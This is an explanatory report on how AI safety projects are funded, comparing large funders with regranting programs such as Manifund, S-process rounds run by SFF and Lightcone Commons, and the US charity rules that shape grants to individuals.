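# Regranting and crowdfunding platforms for AI safety projects

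## How AI safety projects are funded, and what these channels change

AI safety is the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. AI companies and governments do some of it in-house. Small nonprofits, university groups, and people working independently do much of the rest, and they depend heavily on philanthropy.

Most philanthropic money for AI safety comes from a few large funders, each with its own staff and procedure. Newer channels bypass those procedures. In regranting, a donor gives a budget to a regrantor, an individual who decides which projects to fund. In the S-process, a kind of shared grant round, several evaluators rank projects, funders choose which evaluators to follow, and software computes who pays for what. On crowdfunding platforms, projects post public proposals and anyone can contribute. In a donor lottery, donors pool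 their money, and one of them, drawn at random with odds proportional to their contribution, recommends where all of it goes.

These funding channels are recent. Manifund, a nonprofit funding platform, says in *Regranting in 2026* (2026) that it has run AI safety regranting every year since 2023, and Lightcone Commons, which runs S-process rounds, began in July 2026.

### Who gives how much

The figures below come from the November 1, 2026 edition of Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. A dash means Manifund gives no figure.

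| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Formerly Open Philanthropy; mainly the money of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz | $409M | 232 | $1B |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors | $60M | – | $200M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | S-process rounds, until 2026 for Jaan Tallinn alone | $35M | 88 | $64M |
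| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30M | – | $100M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | about $15M | – | $40M |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | 27 | $20M |
| Manifund | Regranting and public project pages | $6M | 144 projects | $8M |
| Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), since August 2026 the Transformative AI Fund | Pooled fund for small, early grants | $1.2M | 20 | $4M |
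| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | 0 | $250M |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund, UK and Sweden | – | – | $100M |
| Lightcone Commons | S-process rounds | $0 | 0 | $45M |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organization that makes fast grants | $0 | 0 | $11M |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Berlin foundation program | – | – | about $10M |

Manifund calls these numbers best guesses, with good reason. The Coefficient Giving figure combines $324.3 million from the public grant list for its AI fund and $85.0 million from the list for a fund on global catastrophic risks. Those lists change as staff re-date and reclassify grants. They are also incomplete, because Coefficient has said that it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and field-building alone, more than its whole AI list shows. The $1 billion for 2026 is its allocation to catastrophic risks in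 general.

Some money may also be counted twice, because AISTOF makes part of its grants through Manifund. Its account there shows $1.75 million for 2025. If Manifund's total of $5.9 million for that year includes those grants, close to 30% of it is also counted in AISTOF's row.

The newer channels are growing fast in dollars, but their share of the field's money has stayed about the same. The 2025 column adds up to roughly $566 million, of which Coefficient Giving supplied a little over 70%. SFF and Manifund, the newer channels listed for that year, distributed about 7%. In 2026, those two and Lightcone Commons together account for about 6% of a total more than three times as large.

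### An ordinary grant, step by step

Coefficient Giving usually finds its grantees itself, though it also runs some open calls. According to its *Grantmaking Process*, a staff member called the investigator identifies a person or organization, holds a first conversation and sends a short write-up to senior colleagues. If those colleagues are interested, the investigator spends one to three months investigating, and the candidate spends about 20 hours answering questions. Complex or multi-year commitments usually take four to six months. The investigator then writes a fuller argument for the grant, and senior staff decide, often within a week or two, whether to approve it conditionally.

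The approval is conditional because the company that employs most of Coefficient's staff generally does not pay grants. It recommends them to another body, such as Good Ventures (the foundation that Tuna and Moskovitz started) or a partner charity like the National Philanthropic Trust. That body does the legal checks and makes the formal decision. More than 99.5% of conditionally approved grants have gone through. In 2024, the median wait from approval to payment was 22 days for a US nonprofit and 76 days for a university outside the United States. Afterwards the investigator checks in, commonly every six months, and by default does not ask for a formal written report.

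The MacArthur Foundation, a large US foundation that funds many causes besides AI, has a similar process but starts from a written proposal. It asks for the organization's annual budget and audited financial statements. A program officer then prepares an analysis for the foundation's leadership, and some programs also need the board's approval. The grantee signs a formal agreement.

Procedures like these suit organizations that already exist. Twenty hours of a candidate's time is small relative to Coefficient's average grant, which was about $1.8 million in 2025 by Manifund's figures, but large relative to a $25,000 pilot. EA Funds, which houses the Transformative AI Fund, argues that many institutional funders don't make grants that small and can rarely evaluate them or reply within weeks. EA Funds was raising money to fill that gap at the time, but the averages are consistent with its argument: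 about $390,000 per grant at SFF, $58,000 at the LTFF, and $41,000 per project at Manifund.

The difference between Coefficient and regranting platforms is one of degree. Coefficient's smallest grants are around $12,000, and some of its senior staff can recommend grants from a small pool without the standard approval, which is very nearly regranting within a large funder.

### Four jobs

That sequence combines four jobs: supplying the money, finding and choosing the projects, taking legal responsibility, and sending the payments. Whoever takes legal responsibility answers to the tax authorities if the money goes to a purpose the law does not allow. Sending the payments is harder than it sounds. After running his first grant round in 2021, the blogger Scott Alexander complained that "sending money is terrible" and handed the payouts of later rounds to Manifund.

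Even Coefficient Giving does not do all four jobs. Tuna and Moskovitz supply most of the money, Coefficient's staff choose what to fund, and the partner bodies do the rest. The newer channels also hand that choice to someone else. Most of these funders and platforms operate under US charity law, which helps explain why the legal job matters so much for small projects.

### Charitable status, fiscal sponsors and donor-advised funds

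A 501(c)(3) organization, named after a section of the US tax code, is roughly what Americans mean by a charity. Under *Exemption requirements*, published by the US tax authority (the IRS), it must operate exclusively for exempt purposes, and none of its earnings may go to private shareholders or individuals. It may not take part in election campaigns or make lobbying a substantial part of its work. In return, it is exempt from federal income tax, and donors can deduct their gifts.

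For a two-person project, forming a nonprofit may not be worth the paperwork. Business Law Today, which is written for lawyers, suggests that the most valuable advice to a client who wants to start a nonprofit may be not to. The usual alternative is fiscal sponsorship, a contract that lets a person or group without tax exemption do charitable work under the status of an existing charity. Donors give to this sponsor, which administers the money for the project. Sponsors typically charge 5% to 15% of revenue, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025), so a $25,000 grant would lose between $1,250 and $3,750.

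According to the Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *What is fiscal sponsorship?*, the sponsor must keep discretion and control over the funds, and the project may not control the sponsor. The Philanthropy Roundtable's *Primer* warns that a sponsor can lose its nonprofit status if it fails to oversee the money and the work lawfully.

A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity from which a donor recommends grants. The NCFP (2026), a US body for family philanthropy, compares it to a personal checking and savings account for giving. The donor contributes cash or appreciated stock, takes the tax deduction immediately, and can decide later where the money should go. The money no longer legally belongs to the donor. Under IRS rules the charity controls it, and the donor can only advise on its use.

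Donor-advised funds are convenient for donors but nearly useless for paying an independent researcher. They are prohibited from making distributions to individuals for any purpose, according to *Taxable Distributions for Donor-Advised Funds*, a guide from the Council on Foundations, an association of US grantmakers. A check to a university for the benefit of a named person counts as a payment to that person. If the charity that runs the fund pays anyway, it owes a penalty of 20% of the amount, and a manager who knowingly agreed owes 5%.

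A charity can fund an organization that is not a charity, such as a for-profit start-up, through a procedure called expenditure responsibility. Following the rules for private foundations, the charity investigates the recipient beforehand, signs an agreement that restricts how the money is used, requires the recipient to keep it in a separate fund, collects regular reports, and reports the grant to the IRS. Few charities will want to do this much work for a $25,000 grant.

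Private foundations, such as those set up by wealthy families, have more freedom. They may make grants to individuals for travel, study and similar purposes if the IRS approves their selection procedure in advance. A foundation cannot avoid this requirement by giving the money to an organization and naming the recipient. According to the IRS's *IRC Section 4945(g) Individual Grants*, the organization must select the recipient itself, completely independently of the foundation.

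A researcher who has left a university job might want $40,000 for six months of work. A donor-advised fund cannot pay her directly, and neither can a family foundation without an approved procedure. A donor can pay her with ordinary cash but gets no tax deduction. A charity can also support her from its general funds if it is willing to take responsibility for the grant. Coefficient Giving pays individuals as quickly as it pays US nonprofits because it can choose which of several entities makes the payment. Most donors have no such arrangement, and platforms like Manifund sell it to them as a service. Manifund invites donors to act as their own regrantors and offers to handle the fiscal sponsorship, get the grant agreements signed and make the transfers.

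According to the Council on Foundations' *Proposed Rule*, the US Treasury and the IRS proposed regulations in November 2023 that would define donor-advised funds more precisely, but had not finalized them as of May 2026. The Council thinks the proposed test could cover funds that nobody currently treats as donor-advised. On the surface, at least, it might cover platform accounts that let donors deposit money and choose who receives it. A rule against paying individuals would then apply to these accounts, and grants to individuals are where the platforms are most useful.

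### Which job goes to whom

| Channel | Supplies the money | Chooses the projects | Carries legal responsibility | Sends the payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Tuna and Moskovitz | Its own staff | Partner charity or foundation | The same partner |
| Pooled fund (LTFF) | Many donors | Fund managers | Host charity | Host charity |
| Regranting (Manifund) | A donor, sometimes the regrantor | The regrantor | Manifund | Manifund |
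| S-process round (SFF) | One or more funders | Evaluators, whom the funders weight | The funders, or charities they pay through | The same |
| Crowdfunding page | Anyone | Each donor, for their own gift | The platform, or a fiscal sponsor | The same |
| Donor lottery | All entrants | The winner | The charity that holds the pot | The same charity |

In almost every row of the table, the people who choose the grants are not the ones legally responsible for them, and their interests can conflict. The LTFF's host was the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that also runs conferences and community programs. In *Closing the LTFF*, the announcement of August 2026, a member of the outgoing team wrote that the grants they were most excited about, which went to individuals, for-profits, or work close to policy, had often created the most legal risk for the host. Over time, the writer had begun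 to consider only grants whose risk the host could comfortably accept. The post calls this a reasonable trade for the Centre to make, and most of what the fund supported caused no trouble. Still, whoever bears the legal risk has some influence over which grants are made, even when the table lists someone else as choosing them.

### More donors, or different deciders

The main question about these channels is whether they bring in new donors or only change who decides how existing donors' money is spent. Money is additional if it would not have gone to AI safety without the channel. Manifund describes its regranting program as a way for donors "less enmeshed in AI safety" to delegate to people who know the field, and money from such donors could well be additional. But Moskovitz, whose fortune already pays for most of Coefficient Giving's work, also became SFF's second funder in 2026 and is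 backing the first Lightcone Commons round.

Re-routing money may be useful in itself if a well-connected regrantor finds a good project that Coefficient's staff would have missed or thought too small to investigate. But a channel that only re-routes money has to be judged on its picks and on how much checking it gives up to make them, whereas one that brings in new donors could leave the field better off even if it chose no better than Coefficient does.

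## Regranting: giving an individual a budget to spend

A donor who gives a regrantor a budget accepts in advance whatever projects that person chooses, within the law and the rules of the charity that holds the money.

A regrantor usually has a different job, spends a few hours a month on grants, and can approve a grant alone. People in other roles that involve spending or directing someone else's money generally need a colleague or the donor to agree. A program officer works full time at a foundation and normally has to persuade senior colleagues, as an investigator at Coefficient Giving does. A fund manager shares a pool with other managers. According to a commenter on Manifund's 2023 launch post who had worked at the LTFF, managers there scored each proposal and the fund paid for those with a high enough average. A donor adviser, such as Longview Philanthropy, researches and recommends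 grants, but the donor can turn any recommendation down.

A regrantor can also be a grantmaker at another funder. Aidan O'Gara was already making grants at Longview when Manifund made him a regrantor in 2025. Manifund said that Longview rarely considered grants under $200,000, and that O'Gara could use the regranting budget for projects Longview might not want to endorse publicly.

### The FTX Future Fund's trial in 2022

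Manifund credits the FTX Future Fund with pioneering the model. The fund was a philanthropic arm of the crypto exchange FTX and made grants to improve humanity's long-term prospects, with AI as one area among many. It announced its terms in February 2022 in *The Future Fund's regranting program*. It had initially invited 21 people and expected most budgets to be between $250,000 and a few million dollars. Any money a regrantor had not spent after six months went back to the fund.

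Regrantors had to come up with their own ideas, talk to the grantees and vouch for the quality of their own work. The fund's staff screened each recommendation for possible harm, conflicts of interest and compliance with charity law, then paid the grantee. The staff said they mainly wanted to fund new things, so they were less likely to approve grants to the usual recipients of money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and was an early source of AI safety funding.

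By June the program was much bigger, with more than 100 regrantors whose budgets ranged from $100,000 to a few million dollars (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022, *Future Fund June 2022 Update*). More than 50 other people had no budget but could recommend grants through a streamlined form, and the fund assigned people to the two arrangements partly at random. It had set aside over $100 million. By mid-June regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million, and 60 of those, worth $11 million, were for AI. Staff usually approved a recommendation within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors for the volume and quality of their grants, and part of the pay depended on whether the fund later backed the projects they had seeded.

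Fast approval changed the outcome in at least one case. A regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student, and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity policy full time. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, which let Leach accept before an offer from a law firm expired.

The staff came away more excited about regranting than about anything else they had tried. They thought they would not otherwise have known about most of the projects. Regranting also took less than half as much of their time per dollar as their open call, which had drawn over 1,700 applications, not counting the regrantors' own hours. However, the staff would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the grants, by value, without giving the regrantors any special deference. More than half of the regrantors had also made no grants about ten weeks after most of them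 joined.

These were early impressions from the people who ran the program. They planned a more systematic review for the autumn, but FTX went bankrupt that November. The final total is unclear. Manifund later wrote that the program distributed about $100 million, which matches the amount the fund had set aside. But the last figure the fund gave for actual grants was $31 million.

### Manifund's program, 2023 to 2026

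Manifund grew out of Manifold Markets, a prediction-market company that had received $1 million through a Future Fund regrant. In 2023, Manifund launched its own program with 14 regrantors, who had budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 each, about $2 million in total, to give away over six months. An anonymous donor supplied $1.5 million of that and nominated the regrantors who received $400,000. Manifund's staff chose those who received $50,000 and included two of themselves to test the site they were building.

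Unlike the Future Fund, which had kept its list of regrantors private, Manifund published everything, including the regrantor's name and reasons. It also didn't pay its regrantors, because Austin Chen, one of Manifund's founders, suspected that the Future Fund's pay scheme had created bad incentives and looked bad.

The program narrowed over the next two years. The 2023 round was open to forecasting, biosecurity and other causes as well as AI, but by March 2025 Manifund described its regrantors as experts in AI safety. In January 2024, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, gave $190,000 toward a set of 3,600 questions that test whether a model has knowledge useful for building weapons of mass destruction or hacking.

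Manifund raised at least $2.25 million for 2025 and announced ten regrantors, each with a budget of $100,000 or more, to make grants of roughly $5,000 to $50,000. It asked large donors to add 5% for its running costs. Three of the ten (O'Gara, Lisa Thiergart and Tamay Besiroglu) had made no publicly recorded grants by July 2026.

Manifund's plans for 2026 depended on how much it raised. With $2 million, it would give 10 to 15 regrantors $100,000 each at first, then more to those who made exciting grants. With $5 million, it would give $200,000 each to 15 people with a good record and $50,000 each to 20 others. Manifund later listed 34 people it wanted as regrantors, not all of whom had agreed to take part, and proposed giving them $50,000 each if it raised $2 million.

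The other change in 2026 was to let donors act as their own regrantors, with a minimum of $50,000 for the year, according to Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting*. The offer is partly for employees of AI companies, who in Manifund's view have long had good taste in projects but could not easily sell their shares. Chen (2026) noted in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Anthropic has since gone public. Leo Gao, a lab employee, ran the pilot program and had made ten grants of $10,000, mostly for technical safety work, by the time of Manifund's *Find funding fast*. Self-funders can also lend or invest. Jueyan Zhang of AISTOF used Manifund to invest $400,000 in one company and lend $400,000 to another. Manifund's general policy is to return any proceeds to the regrantor's account.

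Manifund calls this regranting, but no donor is delegating decisions to someone else, so the arguments below for trusting an individual with other people's money don't apply to Gao's program or others like it.

### One regrant from discovery to payment

In October 2023 Joel Becker, one of the first Manifund regrantors, heard about the plans of Rob Long, whom he considered one of the world's top experts on AI consciousness. Long had experiments nearly ready to run and good contacts at AI companies. He needed only a desk at a company and access to its models, but he wasn't sure whether to ask. Becker found this preposterous and paid $7,200 for five weeks of Long's time, so that Long could do the research instead of applying for jobs.

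The money was already in Becker's budget at Manifold for Charity, the registered nonprofit behind Manifund, so neither of them had to raise any. Under the procedure Manifund published that year, a regrant usually begins with a conversation like theirs. The regrantor then writes a public explanation, and Manifund's staff check that the grant is genuine, legal and consistent with the charity's mission. If they approve it, the money appears in the recipient's account on the site, and the recipient can withdraw it. Manifund expected this to take less than two weeks, and by 2025 it said that money could reach a bank account less than a week after a regrantor's recommendation.

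The staff can veto a grant for any reason, but Manifund says it will "strongly defer" to the regrantor. So for a grant like Becker's, only the regrantor judges whether the research is worth doing.

A donor-advised fund could not have paid Long directly, and $7,200 is well below the smallest grants Coefficient Giving makes. Long later founded Eleos AI, an AI welfare research organization that has since raised more than $2 million. He might have founded it anyway, but it's hard to think of an ordinary funder that would have handled a five-week problem in time.

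### Where the money has gone

By July 6, 2026, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million to 201 projects, according to Manifund's public dashboard, *Where regrantors give*. The 2025 cycle, which ran from April 2025 to June 2026, accounts for 146 of those grants and $2.0 million, and earlier cycles account for the rest.

Manifund lists the amount of every grant in the 2025 cycle, mostly rounded to the nearest thousand dollars. The median grant is about $6,500. The mean is higher, about $13,600, because a few large grants make up much of the total.

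| Size of grant, 2025 cycle | Grants | Total | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 or less | 72 | $183,000 | 9% |
| $6,000 to $25,000 | 56 | $682,000 | 34% |
| $30,000 to $41,000 | 8 | $273,000 | 14% |
| $50,000 or more | 10 | $845,000 | 43% |

The Future Fund's regranting was larger and similarly concentrated in a few large grants. Eleven grants of $500,000 or more made up $23 million of the $31 million total, and the 110 grants under $50,000 came to about $2 million.

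Manifund's smallest grants include $600 to present a poster at a conference in Tokyo and $500 for emergency travel to an event in New York. The five largest recipients together received $865,000, or about 43% of the money.

| Recipient | Amount | Regrantors | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | $365,000 | 5 | Research on how to handle the arrival of superintelligent AI |
| Lyptus Research | $150,000 | 1 | Early-stage AI safety group in Sydney |
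| Lightcone Infrastructure | $135,000 | 4 | Runs the forum LessWrong and the event venue Lighthaven |
| Apart Research | $115,000 | 4 | Brings new people into AI safety research |
| A feature film | $100,000 | 2 | Fiction about humans gradually losing power to AI |

Decisions were also concentrated among a few people. Fourteen people made grants in the cycle, but two of them gave only $100 each. Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, gave about $450,000, and Becker gave about $351,000. Together, Nanda and Becker directed 40% of the money. Ryan Kidd, who runs the research training program MATS, and Chen made 68 of the 146 grants, but these totaled only about $306,000.

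### Do individuals see projects that foundations miss?

Manifund's first reason for giving money to part-time grantmakers when professional organizations exist is that any grantmaker's view is limited by their contacts, location and expertise. Together, many people with different contacts will notice projects that a foundation doesn't.

The Future Fund's experience supports this, since its staff had not heard of most of the projects. Manifund's grant sizes do too. Of its 146 grants in the 2025 cycle, 111 were for $11,000 or less, which is below the smallest grants at Coefficient Giving. Some projects are larger than these figures suggest, because regrantors often split a grant or pay in installments. AI Digest, which makes interactive explainers about AI, received $97,000 in seven pieces. Even so, many of the grants were for one-off requests that a large foundation would never see.

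Small regrants can also alert larger funders to a project. Gavin Leech's review of AI safety research in 2024 started with $8,000 from Nanda. Chen mentioned it in a forum post, and Coefficient Giving paid for the rest.

The largest grants fit the argument much less well. Forethought was already an established organization when it received $365,000 in February 2026, almost a fifth of the cycle's money. Ethan Perez, a safety researcher at Anthropic who gave $100,000 of the grant, wrote that Forethought's work had been among the biggest influences on his own. Nanda, who gave $200,000, was proactive in asking Forethought to apply, as Manifund wants regrantors to be, but he hadn't discovered a new organization.

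In its 2025 guidance, Manifund warned regrantors against this sort of grant. It said that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and others should already know about any organization that had raised more than $1 million. It also said that its donors weren't excited to "funge" with Open Philanthropy, meaning to pay for something Open Philanthropy would otherwise have paid for. If a larger funder would have filled Forethought's funding gap, the regrantors' $365,000 mostly saved that funder money, but if none would have, the grant may have been excellent. One of the regrantors, Alexandra Bates, thought Forethought was at least somewhat short of money, which suggests that no larger funder would have filled the gap but doesn't settle the question.

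Two of Lightcone's regrantors wrote that it struggles to get money from the usual sources. Large funders had certainly heard of it, so the regrantors' advantage was their willingness to fund it, much more than local knowledge. Manifund allows for this, saying that a big funder may pass on a good project because of its reputation or may simply be wrong. That is a reasonable defense of regranting, but it assumes that regrantors have better judgment than foundations, or at least usefully different judgment, which is a bigger claim than that they have different contacts.

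Of the top five, the Sydney group Lyptus and the film look most like projects that regrantors discovered. In funding Lyptus, Becker relied heavily on what his colleagues knew about its founder, which is the kind of information Manifund says regrantors have. Leech paid for nearly all of the film because he admired the team's earlier work. Together the two projects received $250,000, while the other three, which already had public records, received $615,000.

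### Is a person's first $100,000 better spent than a professional's last?

The second premise is that "many people's first $100k of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100k," because of diminishing returns. A professional with hundreds of grants to make funds the best ones first and eventually funds some marginal ones. Someone who has spent years in a field may know two or three excellent opportunities, and $100,000 is enough to fund them.

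Nobody seems to have measured this, and it would be hard to do because the results of the grants being compared may take years to appear. The premise could easily be true on average, but a particular program benefits only if the regrantor's best ideas aren't already on the professional's list and the regrantor gets around to funding them.

How regrantors spent their budgets gives some reason to doubt that they find projects others miss. In the 2025 cycle, Bates gave $100,000, all of it to Forethought and Lightcone. Perez gave $110,000, including $100,000 to Forethought. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research gave Lightcone $25,000, about half of his remaining budget, and wrote that it wasn't the kind of thing he had wanted to fund. He had hoped to support individuals who study scheming, meaning AI systems that secretly pursue goals of their own. If the people closest to the field run out of unseen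 projects before they reach $100,000, the limit may be the supply of such projects. But Perez was in a good position to judge Forethought because he had used its work, and a program officer might have taken months to reach the same view.

The Future Fund's 80% figure also fits the argument about contacts better than a general claim that individuals choose well. If its staff would have approved most of the money anyway, regrantors contributed mainly by finding projects and much less by judging them differently.

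In Manifund's 2025 cycle, six regrantors each gave more than $100,000, and the amounts above $100,000 add up to about $813,000, or 41% of the total. Manifund gives more money to regrantors who choose well, which makes sense. But the more it does so, the more its best regrantors come to resemble professional grantmakers who work in their spare time.

### Does regranting scale more easily than hiring?

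Manifund's third premise is that finding talented people and giving them budgets is much easier than expanding a foundation. A foundation that wants to give away more money has to hire, train and manage people it trusts, and any of those steps can become a bottleneck.

The Future Fund recruited regrantors very quickly, going from about 20 to more than 100 in roughly six weeks, but getting them to make grants was slower. Manifund had the same trouble in 2023, when Chen admitted that grantmaking was slower than he had expected. He has also said that regrantors are less active than he would like and that many grants tend to go out in the last months of a program.

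Regranting still takes work, though most of it becomes unpaid. Manifund would like regrantors to spend at least five hours a month talking to grantees and writing up grants. At that rate, the 35 people in its $5 million plan would together put in about 2,100 hours a year, roughly one full-time job, on their employers' time and in their evenings. Donors benefit from this unpaid work, and one professional would struggle to match 35 people's range of contacts. But the program also takes time from people who are already busy with AI safety research. Manifund argues that regranting at least leaves them in their jobs, whereas hiring them as program officers would not.

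This premise also conflicts somewhat with the one about first $100,000s. Giving away $100 million in budgets of $100,000 would take 1,000 regrantors, and there probably aren't 1,000 people who have good taste and know of undiscovered projects. The Future Fund avoided this problem by setting aside an average of about $1 million per regrantor, but the case for a small first budget doesn't apply to budgets that large. Regranting is probably easier than hiring to scale from $2 million to $5 million, or even to $20 million. It's much less clear that it could absorb a serious share of the more than $1 billion that large funders expect to give in 2026.

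Manifund also says the program finds and trains grantmakers. Its example is Becker, who started as a regrantor in 2023 and by 2025 was on the technical staff of METR, which measures what AI systems can do. Since that was a research job, it's better evidence that Manifund picks able people than that regranting teaches grantmaking. The other evidence for regranting is its results, especially an early grant to the research group Timaeus, which later merged into a much better-funded organization.

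### Objections from other grantmakers and applicants

The commenter who had worked at the LTFF welcomed Manifund's launch in 2023 but had several doubts, including that regrantors would each have to investigate projects alone. He would have set up a back office with at least one full-time person to research and vet teams, follow up afterwards and share the findings with all the regrantors. He also thought he made better grants as part of a team. Chen was open to the idea but wondered what regrantors would then do besides scouting. Manifund has since argued that solo decisions allow more speculative grants and avoid the problems of review by committee.

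Scouting might be enough, though. If the Future Fund's experience is typical, most of a regrantor's value lies in finding people, and shared staff could do the checking without getting in the way. But staff would be expensive for a program this small. One $100,000 salary would be 5% of the $2.0 million granted in the 2025 cycle and would double the contribution that Manifund asks of large donors. The salary would start to look sensible if the program granted $5 million or more.

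The same commenter preferred larger organizations to tiny ones and hoped that regrantors would fund projects inside them. Chen replied that such projects were welcome to apply, but that he had done better as he moved to smaller and younger companies. The 2025 figures partly support the commenter's concern. Half of the grants, 72 in all, were for $5,000 or less, and 17 were for under $1,000. Each took up some of a regrantor's time, and a $500 travel grant can achieve only a limited amount. But the 72 grants used only 9% of the money. If regrantors gave them up in favor of larger organizations, they would make more grants like the one to Forethought, and the program would lose the part of its work that foundations are least able to copy.

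Other commenters worried that the regrantors all knew the same people. One pointed out that the cohort seemed to include nobody from Africa or Latin America. A regrantor answered that they did live in Latin America and that it had "basically no effect" on what they funded. Manifund's staff agreed that the cohort was extremely centered on the United States and the San Francisco Bay Area, and asked for suggestions. The 2026 list has a category for people with interesting networks in other fields, countries or age groups, but its only member is a college student on leave to work at Constellation, an AI safety center in Berkeley. Manifund concedes that the list could use more people in this category. The shortage is a real weakness because the main argument for the program is that different people see different things.

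The harshest criticism is about who gets chosen as a regrantor. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)*, by a volunteer who had maintained a list of AI safety funders for years, calls Manifund's selection "too focused on 'high profile'" people, with too little attention to whether they understand the risks. The reviewer objected in particular to Besiroglu, who had left the research group Epoch to start Mechanize, which the reviewer expects to do harm by automating the economy, and to Leopold Aschenbrenner, who now runs an AI investment fund. The reviewer also thought the regrantors with the best technical understanding, such as Thomas Larsen and Richard Ngo, were not very active.

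Chen disagreed about Besiroglu and Aschenbrenner, and asked critics to judge regrantors by their grants. There was little to judge, because Aschenbrenner had made one grant, which Chen thought was good, and Besiroglu had made none. Larsen and Ngo were inactive only in that they made few grants. The dashboard shows five from one and three from the other in the 2025 cycle, but they gave away about $100,000 and $120,000.

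The criticism that regranting programs pick famous people has some merit, and their selection criteria have moved in that direction. In 2022 the Future Fund said that its regrantors would not just be a "who's who" of effective altruism, and that it would lean toward people without easy access to money. In 2023 Manifund's team said it might even favor people with no grantmaking experience. By 2025 it mostly avoided existing grantmakers, with exceptions like O'Gara, but in 2026 it was excited to invite staff from Coefficient Giving, Longview and Macroscopic. Its 2026 list also includes Aschenbrenner, Hendrycks and the chief executives of MATS and the research group FAR.AI. Donors may well be part of the reason, since someone outside the field can look up a chief executive far more easily than a good judge of unknown researchers. In 2023 the anonymous donor nominated the regrantors with the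 biggest budgets.

Anyone can post a proposal on Manifund's site, but no regrantor has to read it. Applicants who hear nothing may not know whether several regrantors read the proposal and passed or none opened it, whereas a rejection from an ordinary fund at least tells them that a funder considered the request. The reviewer estimated that about two-thirds of the open proposals had no funding, and suggested that Manifund publish success rates and email regrantors a filtered digest of new projects. Chen thought the homepage already gave applicants a fair idea of their chances.

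## Shared grant rounds: the S-process, Lightspeed Grants and Lightcone Commons

In an S-process round, funders see the evaluators' choices before the grants are final and can still change the amount they give, follow a different evaluator, or withdraw. Donors who use regranting learn where their money went only after the regrantor has decided. Andrew Critch, Oliver Habryka and others developed the S-process software for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mostly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer at Skype and an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic. Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the forum LessWrong, has since used the S-process in two programs of his own, Lightspeed Grants in 2023 and Lightcone Commons in 2026.

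### From rankings to grants

The S in "S-process" stands for simulation. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), funders and evaluators use the software to try out many ways of dividing the money before anyone commits to one.

An evaluator draws a marginal value function for each project, a curve that shows how much good another dollar would do at each level of funding. Suppose an evaluator has $220,000 to divide between two projects, Alpha and Beta. She rates the first dollar to Alpha at 10, falling steadily to zero at $200,000, and the first dollar to Beta at 6, falling steadily to zero at $300,000. Alpha gets the first $80,000, because until then another dollar to Alpha is worth more than the first dollar to Beta. After that, the software funds both and keeps their marginal values equal. The money runs out when both values reach 4, with Alpha at $120,000 and Beta at $100,000.

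Only the ratios between a recommender's curves affect the grants. If she doubled every score, the grants would stay the same, so she can't attract more money by being enthusiastic about everything. The funders decide how much she has to allocate.

Funders can rank evaluators the same way. In an example from *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026), a funder who trusts Alice's judgment most funds her recommendations until the next one is only as good as Bob's, then funds both evaluators' recommendations until their next ones are only as good as Carol's. Funders can also ignore the evaluators and rank projects themselves, or combine the two approaches.

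Several funders often want to pay for the same project, so Lightcone Commons splits each shared dollar in proportion to the total budgets of the funders who want to spend it. Suppose one funder has $6 million and wants a project to get up to $100,000, while another has $2 million and wants it to get up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 three to one, paying $75,000 and $25,000, and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

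| Part of the grant | Funder with $6M | Funder with $2M |
|---|---|---|
| First $100,000 | $75,000 | $25,000 |
| Next $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Total | $75,000 | $75,000 |

Each funder pays $75,000, although one has three times as much money, because the smaller funder wants the project to have more. Alone, the larger funder would have paid $100,000 and the smaller one $150,000. Each can spend the money it saves on the next projects on its list, which is why Habryka advises evaluators to rank many more projects than their budgets would cover.

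If the two funders had not coordinated, they might together have given $250,000 to a project that neither wanted to have more than $150,000. Or each might have waited for the other to give first, which Habryka calls "donor chicken".

Earlier versions of the process allocated money differently. In SFF's 2023 version, the software took the evaluators in turn and put each one's money into whatever they currently valued most. Lightspeed's version let every evaluator spend a full budget as if nobody else were in the round, then refunded the overlap. If four evaluators each gave an organization $1,000, each got $750 back to spend on the next project, and the software repeated this until there was almost nothing left to refund.

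At the end of a Lightcone Commons round, each funder locks in an amount and a ranking. If one of them changes anything, the others can respond, and the round closes only when every funder has approved their own grants. Habryka says that if funders keep responding to each other's changes without settling, he will broker a compromise or remove a funder, though he thinks that is very unlikely. Funders who lock in and then don't pay within two months can never take part again.

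### Speculation, venture and direct grants

A round takes months, so all three programs have let some individuals make grants before it finishes. SFF calls these speculation grants, Lightspeed called them venture grants, and Lightcone Commons calls them direct grants. The person who makes one has a budget, as a regrantor does, and can usually act alone. Unlike a regrantor, they can get the money back from the round.

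In Lightcone Commons, if a grantor gives a project $10,000 and the round later funds that project, the first $10,000 of the award goes back into the grantor's budget. For example, if the round awards $60,000, the project receives another $50,000, for a total of $60,000. If the round awards nothing, the project keeps its $10,000 and the grantor has $10,000 less to give.

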